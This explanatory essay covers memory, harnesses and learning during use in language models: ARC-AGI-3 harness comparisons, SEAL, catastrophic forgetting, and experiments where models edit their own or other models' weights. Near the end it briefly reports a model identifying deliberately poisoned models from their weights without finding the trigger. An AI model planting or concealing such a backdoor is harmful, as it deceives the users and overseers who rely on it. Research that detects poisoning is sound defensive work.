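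Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to a basic deficiency in the architecture, but the games support a narrower claim, that models from 2024 and early 2025 didn't reliably commit to a choice they hadn't written down. In the MIT shuffling experiments, small transformers used their activations to work out the positions of shuffled objects, so the architecture can hold unwritten results when training rewards doing so. However, the text determined those positions, which isn't true of a private choice.

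### Large stores and weak control

De Langis and colleagues instead left the material in the context. They gave six open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, standard psychological tests, using 30 versions of each prompt.

| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | About 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | About 0% |
| Remember digits while checking equations | 92–99% | 53% |
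| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether an item matches the one three back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Sort cards by a changing rule | 12–32% | 77% |
| Identify the middle letter among conflicting ones | About 40–60% | 93–96% |

The comparison in the top rows is unfair because people hear each digit once, while the models have the whole list in their input. The bottom two rows are more informative because the models did badly even though their input contained all the information they needed.

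In the card test, the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Picking a rule at random for every card scores about 33%, and five of the six models scored 30% to 32%. The test needs very little storage, because a player can keep a rule while it works and try another when it fails, getting one or two cards wrong after each change. With this strategy in the prompt, Qwen2-72B's score rose from 32% to 48%, but the smallest Llama model did slightly worse.

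Writing out a chain of thought improved an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 47% to 91% on conflicting letters, and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 64% to 98.5%. The models wrote several hundred tokens for a decision that takes a person about half a second.

It helped much less with the cards. Qwen3-8B scored between 22% and 53% depending on the prompt, and the reasoning version of the Llama model never scored above 30%. The chains often reached the 30,000-token limit without an answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B wrote that the feedback had confirmed its rule and then added "But maybe the rule changed?", although its instructions were to keep a rule that worked.

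These are fairly small models, mostly from 2024, and the researchers compressed the larger ones to fit their hardware. The scores are therefore a poor guide to leading systems in 2026, but they show that a model can have a large store and still have weak control.

### Weighing old evidence against new

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues measured one kind of control in models and people on the same task. The task has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player makes 2 to 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the unusual button. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400 at each reasoning setting.

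The researchers assumed that a player keeps a running score *h* for each button and updates it after every press:

*h*ₜ = (1 − β) *h*ₜ₋₁ + Δ*h*ₜ

Δ*h* is the evidence from the latest press. A red result raises the pressed button's score relative to the others by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and a green one lowers it by 1.61, so one green outweighs two reds. β is the memory parameter. At zero, every press counts equally. If β is positive, old evidence fades, and if it is negative, early evidence counts more than late evidence. After ten presses, the first counts (1 − β)⁹ times as much as the last:

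| Player | Fitted β | Weight of the first press (tenth = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.028 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | −0.401 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | 0.020 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.140 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning effort | 0.003 | 0.97 |

At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B gave more weight to early evidence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more weight to later evidence. With longer chains of thought, both weighted early and later evidence almost equally. GPT-OSS-20B's fitted memory value of −0.401 at low effort is uncertain, though, because its final choices were nearly random in the same fit, and random choices contain little information about memory.

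People named the right button in about 61% of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. More reasoning mainly helped models draw the right conclusion from the evidence they had, and some surpassed people at this. It helped much less with choosing which button to press next. A second fitted parameter, which measures how much the evidence so far guides that choice, was 0.38 for people and between 0 and 0.12 for the language models.

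These three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they define working memory differently. Huang and colleagues count only what a model holds without writing it down, while de Langis and colleagues also count the text in its context. The results suggest that models store written information extremely well but use it less reliably. A chain of thought helps most when the model can answer by going through the written record once, as in adding up evidence or finding the middle letter. It helps less when the model has to decide what to look at next or when to abandon a rule.

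### Summaries, files and loops

Engineers can manage a model's memory from outside by changing what the harness keeps in the context. They can measure the effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

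OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarize old text instead of dropping it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company benefits from a higher score. It also published only the combined effect of the two changes, so the result doesn't show what the summaries contributed on their own.

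Files give a model a store that it or the harness can overwrite. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the harness keeps only the latest game board in one file, so old values don't sit beside new ones, and adds every board to a second, searchable log. The vendor itself claims the 99.95% score, for Anthropic's Opus 5. The model could also write and run programs, so the score can't be attributed to memory alone.

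Other systems with memory and tools have done much worse. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one with memory and code tools that scored 5.2% and cost $2,912. In another, six agent roles share files and build a runnable model of the game. It scored 38.1% and cost $18,000. These systems differ in much more than memory, and ARC Prize doesn't check community entries by default.

Huang and colleagues would prefer a solution inside the model, and one candidate is the looped transformer. Each pass through its layers can replace the results of the previous pass, which is closer to Baddeley and Hitch's idea of updating than only adding text is. Looping takes more computation per token. The open-weight models in the three studies don't loop, so those tests can't show whether looping would improve control.

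### One model, two harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compared two ways of handling memory with the same model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own context management, which compacted long conversations and preserved Astra's reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize couldn't read.

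| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by about 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

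That last result makes the gain harder to explain. If Astra wrote little or no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had little to preserve, and the improvement must have come mostly from the summaries or some other difference. For example, OpenAI says it trains its models with their past reasoning retained, so a harness that discards it also puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. Separating these effects would require turning on retained reasoning and compaction one at a time. Repeated runs would also help, since ARC Prize reports only a single run and the Standard scores for "low" and "none" are in an unexpected order.

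Astra's notes in the Standard harness suggest how it managed without its earlier reasoning. It wrote them in a compact shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. The turn number lets a later reader tell a current entry from an outdated one. In a separate harness that allowed code, Astra also wrote programs to store and search the state of a game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and for the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what the game showed. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code or scratch pad, so the code harness tests the model and its tools together.

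ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. When OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 Sol results in July, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one approach without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Some coverage later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

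ARC Prize also says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that the games are much narrower than the real world, with fixed mechanics and goals. Once Astra has worked out how a mechanism behaves, that knowledge stays true, so a good record of it is very useful. In the card-sorting test, by contrast, a rule that worked on the last card can fail on the next one without warning. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore only weak evidence that Astra would cope well when its notes stop being true.

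## What would learning during use contribute?

Astra's weights did not change while it played the ARC-AGI-3 games, so whatever it worked out about them existed only as text and activations. Online learning would make a lasting change to the system itself. Some researchers think that without it, a model's reasoning must stall on any problem that needs a concept the model doesn't have.

### The argument from missing concepts

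Someone who solves the domino puzzle by thinking about the colours of the squares also learns a method, and will probably try it when a friend asks about a different board next week. Suppose a model with fixed weights finds the colouring idea in 2% of its attempts. Once it finds the idea, it can use it for the rest of the conversation, but its chance of finding it for the next user is still 2%.

A harness can solve part of the problem by saving the idea to a file and putting it in later prompts. But a model that knows the idea only from a written definition may have to write out each application, since a single pass through its layers can do only a limited amount of sequential work. If a proof uses the idea 50 times and each written application is right 99% of the time, all 50 are right only about 60% of the time. Most adults, by contrast, know that 7 × 8 is 56 without adding up eight sevens.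 Benson-Tilsen makes a similar complaint, that a model's concepts don't grow to fit new situations.

This is a good argument about speed and reliability, but a weaker argument that reasoning stalls. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours with fixed weights, passing ideas to one another as text. Either the proof needed no concept the model lacked, or the concepts the agents wrote down along the way were enough. Nobody can tell which until mathematicians understand the proof better.

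### The same sentence in the prompt and in the weights

A model can learn different things from reading a sentence in its prompt than from training on it. In 2023, researchers found that models trained on sentences like "Ada Brenner is the composer of *Winter Harbour*" often couldn't say who composed *Winter Harbour*, although they could easily answer when the sentence was in the prompt. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. Next-token training on the sentence raises the probability of those words in that order, but the loss doesn't measure whether the model can answer the reverse question. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find the name from the title or the title from the name.

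*MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports a similar weakness. The MIT researchers had a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and later answer questions without it. The model got about 33% right with no further training, and training directly on the passage barely improved that.

SEAL (2025) has the model write its own training data. After reading a passage, the model writes notes that restate it or draw out what it implies, such as a city's location, age and cultural role. A program then trains a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter, on the notes and tests the result on questions. To teach the model to write more useful notes, the program has it write several versions and trains it on those that led to better answers. Training on these notes worked considerably better than training on the passage itself.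 The notes spell out conclusions the model would otherwise have failed to draw, mostly without adding new premises. SEAL needs questions with known answers to train the note-writing, and it doesn't protect what a model learned from earlier passages when it trains on later ones.

Training on evidence works better than putting it in the context when the evidence comes in many small pieces, as when GPT-3.5 identified the hidden "City 50337". Each training document changes the weights a little, and the changes add up, whereas attention has to combine all the clues when the model answers. So the context seems better for a few facts that the model needs exactly, and training for a regularity spread over many examples. But the experiments used different models and tasks, and GPT-3.5 had no chain of thought, so the boundary could be different for the systems of 2026.

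### Why new training damages old knowledge

Suppose a model computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ with both weights at 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). A user then shows it that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so *w*₂ stays at 1 and *w*₁ rises to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for the old input.

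The weights 3 and −1 would get both cases right. Training on the new case doesn't find them because the loss doesn't include the old one. Large models have the same problem, called catastrophic forgetting, because each weight contributes to many unrelated outputs. The usual defence is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which is easy in a company's training run but awkward for a model meant to learn from one afternoon with one user.

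An exact shortcut exists for a single layer. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Lin Yao, 2026) uses it in a system that edits weights without gradients and stores running totals instead of the old examples. In the tiny model, the totals from both cases give two equations, 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 5 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, so *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1. The shortcut works only while the inputs to that layer keep their meaning, so the totals go out of date if the earlier layers also learn.

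Forgetting also depends on which directions in the activations a change affects. Yao proves that removing a faulty direction from a layer does no damage if normal processing never varies along it, and that the possible damage grows with the amount of variation. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that edit weights, found that language models still lack the precision to patch large models without serious damage elsewhere.

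### Learning without a reliable signal

Reinforcement training works because an automatic check scores each attempt. During ordinary use there is usually no such check. Users may thank the system without testing its answer, or complain about an answer that is correct.

Some forms of test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the input it is processing, use no feedback. One that Yao cites, Tent, changes a few normalisation weights to make the model's predictions more confident. This may raise the probability of a correct label from 0.6 to 0.9, but if the model favours a wrong label, the same update gives that label a higher probability.

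Other designs build weight changes into the network itself. Irie and Gershman's *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* reviews networks in which one part, the programmer, continually rewrites another part's weights in response to the input. These fast weights act as short-term memory, so they are closer to working memory than to online learning. Google's nested learning, from 2025, lets different parts of a network update at different speeds. The fast parts can absorb the current text while the slow ones, which hold older knowledge, barely change. Google tested it on models far smaller than commercial ones, so it is at most a promising design for now.

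### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, two groups tried a more direct method, in which a language model looks at weights and decides how to change them. Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published first, in a blog post on 2 November. *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes their main experiment with language models. In 85 of 96 initial answers to mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion weights, repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a Python environment, practice problems and up to 50 rounds of running the small model.

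Astra traced the repetition to a direction that two layers were adding to the activations, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K. The researchers then had Astra edit Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. They concluded that such edits can remove obstacles to using abilities a model already has, but don't necessarily create new ones.

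Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed another of the post's claims, that Astra can write small game-playing networks weight by weight. They also report criticism that the gain on Qwen shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Their own tests suggest what a model could store by writing weights directly. Astra's networks for the video game Breakout behaved like translated computer programs, and other models could turn one back into Python that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. But when they asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network scored 50%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%, and ordinary training about 97%. Astra therefore did well at writing a concept into weights only when it could state the concept as rules.

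Two weeks after the MIT post, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reported that a model could do this to itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice problems, access to its weights through Python, and 20 chances to run itself. The software blocked gradients and optimizers. In their second protocol, it also tested the finished edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. They report the first eight sessions:

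| Session | The model's edit | Change on reserved problems (points) | Accuracy on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | None | | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias in 7 layers by 3.0 | +2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Changed layer 63 along a direction it had measured | +6.6 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias in 48 layers by 0.5 | +2.5 | 63.8% |
| 5 and 6 | Changed decay rates, then withdrew the edit | +0.2 each | |
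| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept no edit | | |

The time-step bias is a setting in the layers that keep a running memory of the text. According to the model's explanation, raising it makes that memory fade faster, which reduces how often long reasoning gets stuck. Two sessions under an earlier version of the protocol also ended without an edit.

The gain is real by the researchers' test, but it comes from the model finishing more of its answers. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and the share of such answers fell from 33.6% to 26.1% with the session 8 edit. Among finished answers, accuracy was about 86% both before the edit (57.2 / 66.4) and after it (63.8 / 73.9). Session 2 gives the same 86%. The model may have learned to stop repeating itself, but these figures show no sign that it learned any mathematics.

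Fan and colleagues also say the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't build on one another. The three submitted edits happened to come in order of increasing quality, which would occur one time in six if the order were random. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%.

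Their comparison of model sizes has a similar weakness, since it includes only one session per task at each of the smaller sizes. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion versions added random noise to their weights, which broke them. That fits an ability that emerges with scale, but so few sessions can't show how reliable the pattern is. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom, found no independent replication as of 26 November.

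### Does the edit require reasoning?

In a second task, Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model. The copy then solved none of 200 mathematics problems, while the original solved 58.5%. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, compared the largest weight with the typical weight in each output matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and no more than about 162 in the others. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, and the copy then solved 33.0% of the problems. Capping only the faulty matrix would have raised its score to 55.0%.

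This was a sensible diagnosis, but a fixed rule can make it too. Yao's system computes the same ratio for every matrix without a language model, then tries a few standard kinds of edit and keeps one only if it passes a test. One of those edits adjusts the same time-step bias that session 8 changed. In a separate test, the system chose the right kind of edit 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-weight language model with the same tools. Yao wrote the rules after seeing both earlier experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that people would have found these edits without those experiments.

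It does support the caution in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who has a related doubt. He thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people.

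Yao also proves a limit relevant to missing concepts. If a program edits one linear layer without changing the layers before it, that layer can only recombine the features it already receives. Suppose those features are *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and the missing concept is "exactly one of them is 1". The best weighted sum of *a* and *b* plus a constant outputs 0.5 in all four cases, so it can't distinguish them. The network has to compute a new feature, either in later layers or by changing earlier ones, and Yao recommends ordinary gradient training of a small adapter for such cases. Editing several layers at once can overcome the limit in principle, but finding those edits without gradients is hard.

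### Checking a model that keeps changing

The edits from sessions 1 and 8 each gained 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2, in the check on reserved problems. On new problems, one gained 0.5 points and the other 6.6. The check allowed shorter answers than the final test, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, the check is a poor basis for choosing between two edits, even though it used 256 graded problems, which is far better feedback than a model would get from ordinary users.

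The final test was more reliable but took much more computation. It used eight answers to each of 490 problems, with each answer up to 16,384 tokens long, so checking a single edit could take about 64 million tokens. A model that changed every day would need this test every day, and the test covers only mathematics. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every self-made model for safety before anyone uses it, but as the Rio Times points out, they measured only accuracy and whether answers finished.

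Reading the changed weights might eventually replace some of this testing. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to use only the weights to pick out a small language model that someone had deliberately poisoned during training, and it succeeded in all 10 runs. When the poisoning came from extra training afterwards, it succeeded in 7 of 10. But it never found what triggered the bad behavior or described the behavior, so people who received such a warning would still have to work out what had changed.

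### Is continual learning a bottleneck?

Astra achieved near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context management, learning the rules of the games during use without any change to its weights. This result supports combining long contexts with periodic retraining. Retraining can put what proved useful into the next model, with old examples mixed in to prevent forgetting and time to test the result before release.

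Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model fixed during use. The same model can serve everyone, and customers don't want its behavior to depend on what other people told it. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users taught it to post abuse. The Navier–Stokes dispute shows that users may object even when a company only trains a later model on de-identified records of their work.

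The other side can point to work that doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose an agent in a hospital's accounts department produces 100,000 tokens of useful experience a day, and its context window holds a million. After ten days, the window is full. Summaries lose details, and a searchable archive helps only if the agent looks for the right thing. Like Lombrozo's driver on a Wednesday, an agent can have two facts on file and fail to connect them. The next general model won't contain the department's habits either, unless the hospital hands over its records. Sutton's complaint that models don't learn from surprises during use is strongest for this kind of job, where much of the useful knowledge is local and unwritten.

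Even if the hospital is right to want changing weights, it may not need a new architecture. It could train a private adapter on the agent's experience every night, much as SEAL trains one on its own notes, and go back to the previous version if its test results got worse. The case for a new architecture depends on showing that such adapters forget too much or fail to form new concepts. The evidence so far is better for relying on contexts, because Astra's scores come from a direct test of learning during use. But the games have fixed rules and end, and none of the experiments described here follows one system through months of work in which its notes pile up and some of them become false.

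### What a system keeps from its observations

Learning during use also affects whether AI systems can go beyond their training data. A measurement adds a new premise, which is lost if the system doesn't retain it. To accumulate information from outside its corpus, a system must therefore act, observe the result and keep it, in its weights or elsewhere.

The self-edited model learned during use in a very limited way. The grades on its practice answers and the results of its test runs weren't in its training data, because they concern its own behavior. In session 8, it kept only a single number from them, 0.5, which was added to one setting in 48 layers.

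A laboratory assistant could accumulate much more. If a single experiment gives the melting point of a new compound, a line in a file preserves it exactly, while training it into the weights would risk the model recalling it inexactly. But if the laboratory has made 5,000 noisy measurements and the interesting fact is a pattern that no single measurement reveals, the City 50337 experiment suggests that training on them could work better than putting a few hundred in the prompt. An assistant that can run code could also fit a curve to all 5,000, if a person or the model itself has already thought of which curve to fit.
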